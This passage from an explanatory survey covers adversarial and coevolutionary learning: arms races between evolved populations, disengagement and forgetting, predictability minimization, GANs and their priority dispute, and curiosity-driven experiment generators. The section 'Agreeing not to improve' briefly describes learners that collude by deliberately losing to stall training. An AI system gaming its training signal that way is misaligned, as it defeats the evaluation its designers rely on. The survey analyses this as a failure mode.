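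In the second string, a 0 is followed equally often by 0 and by 1, so the enemy predicts no better than chance, but the last two bits always determine the next. In the third string, a predictor needs the last three bits. Only the second string scores above zero, because it contains a regularity that the friend has learned and the enemy has not. If the enemy evolves a longer memory, this score falls to zero, and the generator has to find a string that requires more memory to predict than the enemy has but no more than the friend has.

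The game needs both predictors. Without the friend, the generator does as well with the third string as with the second, and once its strings are too hard for every hostile predictor, the scores no longer show which members of either population are better. Without the enemy, the generator can succeed by printing zeros forever. The friend makes noise worthless, as the veto does in the 1997 system. It is stricter than the veto in one respect, because the friend has to predict the string correctly, whereas a betting module only has to expect that it can. But the friend's ability limits how complicated the discoveries can become, so the friend has to keep improving too.

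Ficici and Pollack found that subtle changes to the rules decided whether the game was open-ended and whether an arms race happened at all. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025), which presents a newer method for evolving opponents against each other, cites their work on how hard it is to avoid both the collapse of one side and an equilibrium in which neither side innovates. It also cites a 2019 study by Moran and Pollack in which mixing cooperation and competition led to greater growth in complexity, which fits the idea of giving the generator a cooperative partner.

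### Tests on which the models disagree

Ficici and Pollack's populations could only learn about each other. In *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, Bongard and Lipson (2005) had two populations compete over something outside themselves, as the betting modules do. Their estimation-exploration algorithm is designed to infer the internal structure of a hidden system with as few trials on it as possible.

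The algorithm alternates between two phases. In the estimation phase, it evolves models that reproduce the results of all trials so far. In the exploration phase, it evolves tests, and in the basic version a test scores higher the more the best models' predictions of its result differ. The algorithm then runs the highest-scoring test on the hidden system, records the result and returns to the estimation phase.

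One hidden system was a finite automaton, a machine with ten internal states that reads a string of ten bits and outputs yes or no. The algorithm evolved two separate groups of 100 models, so that it always had two rivals, and looked for a string on which they disagreed. Testing such a string on the hidden system is certain to show that one of the two is wrong, while a test on which they agree may change nothing. For the same reason, the betting modules get no reward from a program when both predict the same result.

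Bongard and Lipson tested the algorithm on 30 automata, with 40 runs on each. For 21 of them, it found a perfect model in significantly fewer trials than two other methods, one that used random strings and one that received the answers to all 1,024 possible strings in advance. There was no significant difference for the other nine. Disagreement was especially useful when an automaton gave the same answer to almost every string, because it helped the algorithm find the exceptions.

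The other applications used different criteria for a good test.

| Hidden system | What made a good test | Trials | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-state automaton | The two models disagree | About 200 | All 1,024 strings | A perfect model in both cases |
| Network of interacting genes | Few genes end at zero or at their maximum | 55 | 56 random trials | Better only for the largest, densest networks |
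| Walking robot with unknown weights and sensor delays | The robot walks far | 20 | 600 trials without a model | The same distance |
| Walking robot that has lost a lower leg | The robot walks far | 10 | About 1,500 trials without a model | About twice the distance |

These savings apply only to trials on the hidden system, and achieving them required many more trials on the algorithm's models. One run with a damaged robot took about four hours on a computer of the time. The "hidden" robots were also simulated. Bongard and Lipson later applied their approach to two real systems and four simulated ones in *Automated reverse engineering of nonlinear dynamical systems*, and obtained equations that people can read.

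The algorithm has no equivalent of the veto. It assumes that the hidden system is consistent, and Bongard and Lipson list inconsistent behavior as one reason it might fail to find a suitable model. If part of the system behaved randomly, models fitted to its past behavior could keep making different predictions about what it would do next, and the algorithm would keep testing that part. A consistent system doesn't cause this problem, which is one reason the method needs no bets. Each model is also scored only on how well it explains the data, so another model's mistakes don't improve its score.

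### When one side gets too far ahead

Disengagement occurs when one side is so far ahead that neither gets a useful learning signal. If every model fails every test, all models have the same score, as do all tests, and the algorithm can only choose among them at random. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, point out that a population close to the optimum will probably get worse during disengagement, because most random changes to a good solution are harmful.

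Bongard and Lipson's own algorithm had this problem in later experiments. Suppose three models predict that a quantity will reach 2, 5 and 9, but it reaches 40. The test scores well because the models disagree, but all three are so wrong that the result hardly shows which is closest to the truth. A few such results in the records can make all the models look equally poor.

*'Managed Challenge' Alleviates Disengagement in Co-evolutionary System Identification* (Bongard and Lipson, 2005) describes a remedy for disengagement called a "test bank". If the best model's error stays above a threshold after a new trial, the algorithm sets that trial aside. Once the best model's error on that trial has fallen below twice the threshold, the algorithm brings it back instead of running a new trial on the hidden system.

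Bongard and Lipson tested the bank on a pair of differential equations. They ran four versions of the algorithm 60 times each, with and without the bank and with either chosen or random tests. The version with chosen tests and the bank found more accurate equations from fewer trials than any of the others, and in a typical run it recovered the exact pair

$$x' = y + y^2, \qquad y' = -x + \tfrac{1}{5}y - xy + \tfrac{6}{5}y^2 .$$

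The algorithm already had the numerical constants, so it only had to find the form. In the opposite task, where it knew the form and had to find the constants, the bank still saved trials but did not clearly improve accuracy with chosen tests. The bank also filled up much faster with chosen tests than with random ones, which confirms that disagreement tends to select hard tests. *Co-evolutionary Variance Can Guide Physical Testing in Evolutionary System Identification* (Zykov, Bongard and Lipson, 2005) uses the amount of disagreement as a guide to control the difficulty of the tests themselves.

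Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy, reduced virulence, changes the reward. It takes its name from parasites that survive better if they don't kill their hosts. Let $x$ be the share of opponents that a test defeats, relative to the most successful test, and let $v$ be the chosen virulence. One suitable formula for the test's score is

$$f = \frac{2x}{v} - \frac{x^2}{v^2},$$

which is highest at $x = v$. With $v = 0.75$, a test that defeats three quarters as many opponents as the best one scores 1, and the best test scores only 0.89. The tests that survive are therefore hard but passable. Cartlidge and Bullock found that this reduced disengagement in a simple problem where the aim is to evolve strings with as many ones as possible.

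The right value of $v$ depends on how unequal the two sides are at the time. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) describes a method that adjusts $v$ continuously. It was more efficient than a fixed virulence on sorting networks and maze navigation. Such a rule would not transfer directly to the zero-sum bets of the 1997 system. A module that keeps losing in that system can veto further bets, which limits its losses but also leaves it nothing to learn from.

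### Going round in circles and forgetting

Populations can also keep changing without getting better, much as gradient learners circle in matching pennies. Pollack and Blair give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. A population that plays "tit for tat", copying the opponent's last move, can give way to players who always cooperate. Players who always defect can then easily exploit them.

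The first step happens because no opponent in the population punishes it. Suppose a game has ten rounds. In each round, both players score 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. Against tit for tat, both tit for tat and unconditional cooperation score 30 over the game, so chance decides which spreads. If the algorithm has kept one defector from an earlier generation and everyone must also play against it, tit for tat scores 9 in that game and the cooperator scores 0. An archive of past opponents therefore preserves a skill that the current population no longer tests.

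Forgetting occurred in Pollack and Blair's first backgammon run. The champion's share of wins against Pubeval rose to about 33 percent by generation 20,000 and then faltered, although challengers were succeeding more often than before. Because each match had so few games, lucky challengers could pull the champion away from good play. Requiring challengers to win more games reduced the problem, but when Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times, raising the requirement on the same schedule, only one player became competitive. All ten became competitive when the requirement instead rose only after more than 15 percent of challengers were succeeding.

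As *The challenge of accurate evaluation* explains, opponents that just change over time do not guarantee progress. One response, Pareto co-evolution, treats every opponent or test as a separate goal, so a candidate replaces another only if it does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. Bongard and Lipson's algorithm gets a similar benefit more simply by requiring each new model to explain the old trials as well as the latest one. This works because the system being modeled is fixed, so the results of old trials stay valid. An archive of opponents, by contrast, contains only the strategies that earlier generations happened to find.

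Archives can require a lot of computing resources, and they don't prevent every failure. Cartlidge and Bullock note that few of the established remedies, which include a "hall of fame" of past champions, deal with disengagement. The 2011 method for adjusting virulence was also more efficient than an archive based on Pareto co-evolution. More recently, theorists have studied when an algorithm needs such help. Benford and Lehre developed a way to prove the necessary and sufficient conditions under which a co-evolutionary algorithm reliably keeps a Nash equilibrium after finding it.

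Schmidhuber's PowerPlay prevents its problem solver from forgetting how to do earlier tasks. The system invents each new task together with a change to the solver, and accepts the pair only if the old solver fails the new task and the changed solver can do it along with all earlier ones. It looks first for the pairs it can find fastest, so it begins with simple tasks. Requiring the solver to keep its earlier abilities would have prevented the loss of knowledge that can occur in the 1997 system when the winner overwrites the loser.

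If this rule requires a test of all earlier skills for every addition, 1,000 skills require about 500,000 tests, even if no attempt fails. *First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) describes how a recurrent network under this rule increasingly selected tasks that it could check quickly, because they changed few of the weights on which earlier skills depended. The network also often reused parts of old solutions. Its repertoire kept growing, but the rule allows only growth, and the tasks it invents need not be useful.

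*POWERPLAY* (2011) also describes a softer version, which accepts a change if the probability of forgetting any earlier solution is below a set limit. Even with a low limit, the risk accumulates over many changes. If each of 100 changes has an independent 1 percent chance of erasing an earlier solution, the system has only a 37 percent chance of making them all without a loss.

### Agreeing not to improve

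In a mediocre stable state, both sides stop improving even though better play is possible. Pollack and Blair describe learning as a second game between a teacher, who tries to expose mistakes, and a student, who tries to avoid exposure. In self-play, the same player has both roles. A chess program that always draws against itself has reached an equilibrium in this second game and stops learning. In games without draws, a player could do the same by taking turns losing to itself on purpose.

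This seems to conflict with the argument that zero-sum rewards make collusion pointless. Each game of backgammon is zero-sum, but the training procedure keeps the champion unless a challenger clearly beats it. Pollack and Blair played the games in pairs, with each side moving first once. If champion and challenger both deliberately lost every game in which they moved second, each pair would end one to one, and the champion would stay until a mutation changed this behavior. The bets in the 1997 system would not reward this arrangement, but modules that vetoed every experiment would also reach a stable state.

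Pollack and Blair think that backgammon prevents this kind of collusion because a few dice rolls can reverse the outcome even late in the game, which makes it hard for a player to settle into a safe routine. They argue that randomness alone is not enough, since Monopoly is also random but an early lead in it tends to grow. They inferred this from the nature of the game and did not test whether learning would stop without the reversals.

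For games without such help, the usual remedy is to maintain diversity. Hillis's parasites did this by attacking whichever flaw was most common. Another method, resource sharing, divides the credit for beating an opponent among all the candidates that can beat it, so a candidate with a rare skill scores well even if it is otherwise weak. Cartlidge and Bullock compared resource sharing with reduced virulence in a simple matching game and found that they have different effects. Reduced virulence prevents disengagement, which could also make the search less likely to halt in a mediocre stable state.

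### Programs written by language models

Language models have since replaced random mutation. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues used one to write and revise programs for Core War, a game in which short programs fight for control of a simulated computer. In each round, the model has to produce a program that defeats all the previous champions, so the method has a built-in archive of past opponents. Over many rounds, the programs became better at fighting human-written programs that had played no part in their evolution, which is stronger evidence of progress than wins over their own predecessors.

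The programs from separate runs also behaved more and more alike. In Core War, this may only mean that a good general strategy exists and every run approaches it. Similar convergence would be a bigger problem for two learners that depend on each other for surprises, because an archive can keep them from losing old skills but can't give them new things to disagree about.

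## How do adversarial networks find regularities in fixed data?

The populations and modules described so far choose what to test. Two other kinds of adversarial system take no actions, and their networks compete over a fixed collection of data, such as photographs. In predictability minimization, which Schmidhuber introduced in 1991, an encoder network describes each item, and predictor networks try to guess parts of the description. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in 2014, a generator imitates the data and a discriminator tries to spot the imitations.

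### Descriptions whose parts cannot predict each other

Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, gives the encoder several output units, each of which turns a data pattern into a number between 0 and 1. Every unit has its own predictor, which sees the values of all the other units and guesses the missing one. If $y_i^p$ is the value of unit $i$ for pattern $p$ and $P_i^p$ is the predictor's guess, the two sides compete over

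$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \sum_p \left(P_i^p - y_i^p\right)^2 .$$

The predictors learn to reduce $V$ and the encoder learns to increase it. Surprise is therefore squared prediction error, as in the 1990 agent, but the encoder increases it by changing how it encodes the data.

The aim is a factorial code, in which the units are statistically independent, so the probability of a pattern is the product of the probabilities of its unit values. Such a code doesn't store anything twice. For example, when an object in an image moves, its pixels change together. If several objects move independently, a factorial code would record each object's position only once.

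To see why the encoder tends towards such a code, assume that the predictors are perfect. Each then guesses the average value of its unit given the others, and its mean squared error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_i) - \mathrm{Var}(P_i),$$

the unit's variance minus the part that the other units explain. The encoder can increase the first term by making the unit vary as much as possible. A number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, which it reaches only if it is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The encoder can reduce the second term to zero by making the other units useless for guessing this one. If every unit reaches an error of 1/4, the units are binary, balanced and independent.

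An encoder might represent eight equally likely patterns with three binary units, each on for half the patterns. The first two units are independent, and the encoder can use the third in different ways.

| Third unit | Different codes for the eight patterns | $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the other two | 8 | 3 |
| Copies the second unit | 4 | 1 |
| On when exactly one of the other two is on | 4 | 0 |

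With the first choice, the values of any two units narrow the eight patterns down to two, one with the remaining unit on and one with it off. The predictor's best guess is therefore 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. Summing this over three units and eight patterns and halving the result gives $V = 3$. Each pattern also has its own code, so the code loses no information. With the last choice, every pair of units is independent, but any two determine the third. A linear predictor could not capture this dependence and would leave $V$ at 3, which is one reason Schmidhuber used nonlinear networks.

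If the eight patterns are black-and-white images of 16 pixels, the data contain only eight of the 65,536 possible images, and the encoder has learned to identify each with three bits. But its units need not correspond to anything a person would recognize. Suppose the images show a circle or a square, in black or white, on the left or the right. All 40,320 ways of giving the eight images different three-bit codes score 3, so the score doesn't favor using one unit for shape, one for color and one for position.

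The formula also rewards noise. A pixel that is randomly on half the time, independently of everything else, would make an ideal unit, and the predictors cannot exclude it. Schmidhuber avoided this problem by concentrating on noise-free data.

### Toy patterns and real images

The argument above only works if every unit can reach an error of 1/4, which may be impossible when some patterns are more common than others. Schmidhuber conjectured that a factorial code maximizes $V$ whenever one exists, but proved this only in special cases. One of his examples has four patterns with probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9. Over nine presentations, a factorial code gives $V = 2$, while a code whose units depend on each other gives 1.9. Because these values are so close, a network can easily settle on the wrong code. In seven of ten runs the system found a factorial code, and in the other three it gave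 the same code to different patterns. Schmidhuber also suspected that finding factorial codes is NP-hard in general. If it is, no fast method is likely to work for every set of patterns.

Results on 16 equally likely patterns depended heavily on how the input represented them. When each pattern had its own input line, only one of ten runs found a factorial code with four units, and four more distinguished 15 of the 16 patterns. With four input bits, a different training procedure succeeded in nine of ten runs, but those bits were already independent, so the encoder could have copied them. When the system had four units for four patterns, five of ten runs found a factorial code with two units and kept the other two constant.

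In *Semilinear Predictability Minimization Produces Well-Known Feature Detectors* (1996), Schmidhuber, Eldracher and Foltin moved predictability minimization from toy patterns to real photographs. They acknowledge that the method had had no serious practical applications until then. Without a teacher or much preprocessing, the encoder developed some units that respond to edges at particular angles and others that respond to a dark spot with a bright surround. Image-processing systems use similar features for compression. Further experiments in 1999, with artificial and real images, produced such detectors under a wide variety of conditions.

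Edges are a plausible result because neighboring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness. Units that each encoded the brightness of one point would therefore be easy to predict from one another, while a unit that responds to a sudden change in brightness is harder to predict from its neighbors. These experiments show that the competition can find real structure in images, but it found only simple features that researchers already knew.

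### Telling real images from fakes

In an interview, *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (Bauman, 2025), Goodfellow recalls having the idea for GANs at a party in Montreal in May 2014. Fellow students wanted to judge generated images by comparing statistics for every triple of pixels with those of real photographs. An image of a thousand pixels has about 166 million triples, far too many to check. Goodfellow suggested training a second network to learn which features to compare.

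Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, have the generator $G$ turn a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image $x$ and estimates the probability that it came from the data. Their objective is

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\ln(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The discriminator scores higher when it gives real images a high probability and generated ones a low probability. The generator affects only the second term, which it reduces by making images that the discriminator gives a high probability of being real.

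For a fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple form. Suppose an image occurs with probability $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ in the data and $p_g(x)$ among the generator's outputs. The discriminator's estimate for that image should maximize $p_{\text{data}}\ln D + p_g\ln(1-D)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

If an image is three times as common in the data as among the fakes, the discriminator should give it a 0.75 probability of being real. The generator can then improve its score by producing that image more often. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the discriminator is also like a teacher, because it estimates how many times as common an image is in the data as among the fakes and passes this information to its opponent.

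With the best discriminator in place, the objective becomes

$$-\ln 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g).$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is zero only when they are equal, so at equilibrium the generator produces every kind of image exactly as often as it occurs in the data. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every image, so its output no longer contains any information. The generator has learned to draw samples, but it can't compute the probability of a given image. Perfect predictability minimization on the eight patterns ends in much the same way, because the encoder has learned the code and every predictor outputs 0.5.

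A generator can match the data without finding a regularity. If the data are a finite set of photographs, it could match them perfectly by replaying them at random. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the generator may be less prone to copying because it never receives the photographs, only the discriminator's gradients. They also printed the nearest training image beside some of their samples to show that the generator had not memorized the training set.

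In practice, the generator usually has a different objective. Early in training, its images are so poor that the discriminator confidently rejects them, and the gradient of $\ln(1-D)$ almost disappears. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest that the generator maximize $\ln D$. For a fake that the discriminator gives a 0.01 probability of being real, this makes the gradient at the discriminator's final output 99 times as large. According to the tutorial, the game is then no longer zero-sum.

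The equilibrium result also assumes that training can adjust the generator's probability distribution directly. Real training adjusts a network's weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues state that their proofs do not apply in that case. They rely instead on how well such networks perform in practice.

### When the generator repeats itself

In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few kinds of image. Suppose the data contain the ten handwritten digits equally often, but the generator makes only perfect 1s. A fully adapted discriminator gives every 1 a probability of $0.1/(0.1+1) \approx 0.09$ of being real and every other digit a probability of 1, so this is not an equilibrium. But if the generator learns too much before the discriminator adapts, all its outputs can move to whichever digit the discriminator currently finds most convincing. After the discriminator adapts, they may all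 move to another digit. Goodfellow and colleagues called this danger "the Helvetica scenario" and warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why generators can miss part of the data. The standard objective only trains the discriminator to separate real images from fake ones. If a single boundary does this, the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past that boundary, without covering the rest of the data. The paper uses an objective in which the discriminator scores each fake relative to a real image, which keeps a boundary near every real example. Earlier work proved that this objective has no local minima in which the generator misses part of the data.

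A better objective doesn't ensure that gradient learning will reach the solution. Huang and colleagues prove that training with the relative objective can fail to converge, and add the penalties

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\lVert\nabla_x D\rVert^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fake}}\lVert\nabla_x D\rVert^2 .$$

These penalties discourage the discriminator from changing its score sharply when an image changes slightly. Once the generator matches the data, a flat discriminator no longer pushes it away. If the discriminator is a straight line with slope $y$, $R_1$ equals $\gamma y^2/2$, and with $\gamma = 1/2$ this is the extra term that made the learners settle in the $xy$ game. Huang and colleagues prove that either penalty is enough for training to converge if it starts near the solution.

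Their experiment shows that this guarantee can be of little use early in training. The data had 1,000 equally common kinds of image. With $R_1$ alone, training diverged under both objectives. With both penalties, training was stable, and the generator covered 693 kinds under the standard objective and all 1,000 under the relative one. On photographs of faces, a modern network with the relative objective and both penalties reached a Fréchet Inception distance (FID) of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. FID compares the features of generated and real images, and lower is better.

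Claims that one GAN is better than another need some caution because results depend so much on tuning. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in a large comparison most variants performed about equally well after careful tuning and several restarts, and none beat the original. The test with 1,000 kinds of image is more convincing than most because changing only the objective let the same small network cover many more of those kinds.

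### Adversarial training after GANs

GANs no longer lead image generation. Goodfellow told Bauman that a large part of the reason is the difficulty of training one network inside the training loop of another. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) describes diffusion and flow matching as the dominant methods for continuous data such as images. These methods typically run a network many times for each image, whereas a GAN's generator runs once, so adversarial training is still useful for turning slow generators into fast ones, usually alongside other objectives.

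Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, drop the other objectives and use only adversarial training to turn a trained diffusion model into one that produces an image in a single step. Starting from the model SDXL, they reached an FID of 11.03 on a standard set of 10,000 captioned images, better than the original model running many steps. Since the generator starts with everything the diffusion model had learned, this is evidence that adversarial training can refine a good model, not that it could have discovered the same regularities from scratch.

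The work also shows how two learners can adapt to each other instead of to the data. A frozen network extracts features from each image, and a random mixing step combines them before they reach the discriminator. When this mixing stayed fixed, the generated images improved quickly and then slowly got worse, although the discriminator could still tell them from real ones. Li and colleagues replaced the mixing in saved discriminators, and the average gap between the discriminators' scores for real and generated images fell from about 5.0 to about 0. This drop alone is weak evidence that the learners had adapted to each other, because a discriminator trained with one mixing would be unlikely to work with another anyway.

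In a second, more informative test, Li and colleagues trained new linear classifiers to tell real images from generated ones, and this was harder with the old mixing than with a new one. The generator had apparently corrected the flaws its opponent could detect through the old mixing and left others in place. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps prevented the late decline. Hillis's sorting networks also benefited from a more varied opponent, but that variety came from evolution rather than a random number generator.

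### Who had the idea first?

The dispute over priority began with predictability minimization (PM), which the June 2014 preprint of *Generative Adversarial Nets* did not mention. In the paper's reviews, published by NIPS, an unnamed reviewer whom Goodfellow later identified as Schmidhuber asked whether the method should be called "inverse PM". PM turns complicated data into independent outputs, while a GAN turns independent random inputs into complicated data. The reviewer liked the idea but thought the paper might not yet be strong enough for the conference.

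The conference version of "Generative Adversarial Nets" lists three differences between predictability minimization and GANs. It describes predictability minimization as an addition to some other training goal, whereas competition is a GAN's only training goal. It says that a predictor and a unit compete over a single number, whereas a generator gives its opponent a whole image. It also says that predictability minimization is an optimization problem, whereas a GAN is a minimax game, in which one player maximizes what the other minimizes.

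The first and third differences don't hold for the 1992 experiments. In all of them, the encoder was trained only to maximize the same $V$ that the predictors minimized. Those two differences do hold for other versions in the same paper, which add terms for recovering the input or keeping the units binary. The second difference holds for the experiments, and so does the reversal of direction that the reviewer pointed out. Goodfellow wrote in 2017 that he saw no significant connection between the methods. He and Schmidhuber planned a joint paper on the question, but it does not seem to have appeared.

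Schmidhuber (2019), an early version of his 2020 survey, corrects the claim about the minimax game and argues more broadly that GANs are an application of his 1990 curious agent. The generator is the controller, and its action is to produce an image. The environment returns 1 if the image belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise, and the discriminator is the world model that predicts this result. If the discriminator predicts 0.7 for a new fake, the result is 0 and the squared error is 0.49. A controller rewarded for that error learns to make images that the discriminator wrongly predicts are in the set.

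The dates favor Schmidhuber. In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier traces the 1990 system to a technical report from that year and a peer-reviewed paper from August 1991. Schmidhuber dates GANs to 2010–2014. In 2010, someone outside the field described a generator and a competing classifier in a blog post but did not build them.

The technical match is close but not exact. A GAN's discriminator also trains on real images, which the generator did not produce. Without them, the correct answer would almost always be 0, and the discriminator would learn nothing about what real images look like. A GAN also labels an image by its origin, not by whether it belongs to the set. If the generator exactly reproduced a training photograph, Schmidhuber's environment would return 1, and a discriminator that predicted this would make no error, so the generator would get no reward. In a GAN, the same image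 would be labeled fake, so a discriminator that classified it as real would be wrong, and the generator would do very well.

Labeling a pattern by whether it belongs to the data set, instead of by whether it was generated, makes little difference for photographs, because a generator almost never reproduces one exactly. It makes a large difference if only ten patterns are possible. The discriminator could then learn which of them belong to the set and never be wrong again, and nothing would push the generator to produce them in the right proportions. The 1990 system introduced the general principle of rewarding one network for another's errors, but the proof that competition can make a generator match the data depends on the labels and real examples that the 2014 paper introduced.

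### A question that neither network can change

In the 1997 betting system, a test of whether an image belongs to the set would be one program among many. In a GAN, it is essentially the only test. The generator determines the image but cannot switch to another test, such as whether the image's left half mirrors its right, and the discriminator must classify every image it receives. Predictability minimization is slightly more flexible because each binary unit acts as a yes-or-no test of the pattern, and the encoder determines what is tested. But the predictors' task never changes, and the encoder can only test the data it receives.

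A GAN avoids the noisy-television problem because its discriminator always answers the same question, whether an image is real or generated. The answer is settled before the discriminator sees the image and would be the same on a second check, so the generator can't earn reward from a random outcome as the 1990 controller could. As the generated images improve, however, they contain less evidence of their origin, and at equilibrium the discriminator can do no better than chance. Two betting modules that had learned this would veto the experiment and look for another, but a GAN's networks have no other experiment to try.

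Goodfellow considers this appropriate for GANs, which are designed to produce new examples of the data without inventing anything outside it. A person has to supply another dataset for them to learn something else. A betting module that had nothing left to learn from a set of photographs could instead propose a program that moves the camera.

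## Has the betting idea been rebuilt with neural networks?

Researchers have rebuilt parts of the betting idea with neural networks, but apparently never the whole design. Some of their systems invent yes-or-no experiments, as the 1997 modules did. Others look for actions whose results several models predict differently. In both kinds, a single learner decides what to try, and the predictors cannot reject its choice.

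### An experiment written as a network

The neural system closest to the betting idea is the 2022 one by Herrmann and colleagues. A controller generates each experiment as a small network, and a world model predicts its yes-or-no result. The researchers tested the idea in two separate setups.

In the first, an agent moves through a two-dimensional field of forces that contains a hidden goal. It observes its position and velocity and can push itself in any direction. Each experiment is a single-layer network plus a number that sets how long it runs, up to 100 steps. One output gives a result between 0 and 1, and a result above 0.5 counts as "yes".

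Both learners use the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability:

$$\mathrm{bce}(m, r) = -r\ln m - (1-r)\ln(1-m).$$

Let $s$ be the starting state, $\theta$ the experiment and $M(s,\theta)$ the model's probability of "yes". The model and the controller $C$ minimize

$$L_M = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{bce}(M(s,\theta),\, r)\big], \qquad L_C = \mathbb{E}\big[-\mathrm{bce}(M(s,C(s)),\, \tilde r) - R_e\big].$$

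Here $r$ is the result rounded to 0 or 1, $\tilde r$ is the result before rounding, and $R_e$ is the external reward, which includes a penalty of 0.1 per step. The minus sign before the cross-entropy means the controller gains when the model is wrong. If the model assigns a probability of 95 percent to "yes", the controller receives 3.0 when the result is a clear "no" and only 0.05 when it is a clear "yes".

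Training starts with 100 random experiments and then repeats this loop 1,000 times:

1. The controller writes an experiment for the current state.
2. The agent runs it, and the system stores the starting state, the experiment and the answer.
3. The model trains for 100 steps on the stored experiments.
4. The controller trains for 100 steps. For each step, the system moves the environment to an earlier state, runs a new experiment there and passes the gradient back through the simulated physics to the controller.

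Reaching the goal earned a reward of 100, but this reward supplied no gradient for the controller to follow. The researchers made 30 runs, each with its own force field and goal. The controller's experiments reached the goal more often per step than random experiments did. A controller with only the external reward usually never reached it.

The invented experiments lasted 22.9 steps on average, compared with 50 for the random ones. The score divides each success by the length of the experiment, which could favor short ones, so the researchers also tried random experiments averaging 20 steps. These did about as well as the longer random ones, so length does not explain the difference. But the score counts only the runs in step 2, not the many extra runs in step 4. The test therefore shows that surprise led the controller to useful places, but not that it reduced the total amount of interaction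 needed.

Over time the experiments became longer despite the penalty, and the model predicted new ones more accurately. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the controller was running out of short experiments that could surprise the model. This is plausible, but the model's loss uses the rounded result of an experiment, while the controller's reward uses the unrounded one. Suppose the result is 0.51, which counts as "yes", and the model had given "yes" a probability of 99 percent. The model's loss is 0.01, but the controller's reward is 2.26, about half of what it would be if the model were completely wrong. The controller can therefore be rewarded for undecided results that the model classifies correctly. A count of results near 0.5 would show whether this happened.

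Like the 1990 agent, this controller would be drawn to noise, but the force field has none because it is deterministic.

### Thought experiments without a world

The second setup has no environment at all. Each experiment is a recurrent network with three hidden units and no inputs, which computes until one of its outputs tells it to stop. The controller's reward is the information gain, averaged over all stored experiments $\mathcal{D}$:

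$$R = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\theta\in\mathcal{D}} \mathrm{KL}\big(M_{\text{after}}(\theta)\,\|\,M_{\text{before}}(\theta)\big).$$

It measures how much the model's predictions change when the model trains on data that include the new result. The controller receives only this number and is trained with reinforcement learning on a record of the last 1,000 experiments.

Across 20 runs of 30,000 experiments each, the reward rose or fluctuated briefly, then declined steadily. The experiments also became slightly longer, although nothing penalized or rewarded length. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the model learns to predict short computations first. They also point out that some decline in the reward is inevitable, because each new result makes up a smaller share of the training data. The plotted results include no randomly generated experiments for comparison, so they don't show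 whether the controller's experiments were better than random ones.

Both setups keep the abstract question with a yes-or-no answer, and both fix the procedure and the test in advance. But they drop the symmetry between the two learners because, as in the 1990 agent, the controller makes no predictions and the model cannot refuse an experiment. The second setup isn't zero-sum, since the controller earns the most reward when the model learns most. Herrmann and colleagues left combining the two setups for future work. They also doubt that writing and reading raw weights will work well for large networks, and their experiments were tiny.

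### Several models and one explorer

Another group of systems keeps the idea that an experiment is worth running when forecasts of its result differ, which Bongard and Lipson had also used to choose tests. In *Model-Based Active Exploration*, Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2019) name the 1997 betting modules as their inspiration and call their method, MAX, a great simplification. MAX trains an ensemble of models of the same environment, each starting from different random weights. The models place no bets and only learn to predict, while a separate learner, the explorer, earns reward for actions whose results they predict differently.

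The reward follows from the information gain. Suppose there are $N$ models, all equally likely to be right, and model $i$ gives the next state $x$ a probability $p_i(x)$. Let $\bar p(x)$ be the average of these probabilities. Once the agent observes $x$, Bayes' rule changes the probability that model $i$ is right from $1/N$ to $p_i(x)/(N\bar p(x))$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old probabilities, averaged over the results that the ensemble expects, is

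$$u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_x p_i(x)\ln\frac{p_i(x)}{\bar p(x)} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i).$$

$H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a forecast. The reward is therefore the uncertainty of the average forecast minus the average uncertainty of the individual forecasts. Two models and an action with two possible results are enough to show the effect.

| Action | Model A's probability of the first result | Model B's | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Reward |
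|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin that both know is fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Pressing an untested button | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The average forecast is 50 percent in both rows, so a single model that predicted 50 percent could not distinguish the coin from the button. The ensemble can, because its members' forecasts are uncertain for the coin but conflict with each other for the button. In betting terms, with the logarithmic score described earlier, $u$ is a model's expected winnings, averaged over the ensemble, against an opponent who always uses the average forecast.

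The formula does not include the actual result, so the explorer can calculate the reward before it acts, whereas prediction error is only known afterwards. This lets the explorer plan a route to a distant, untried action.

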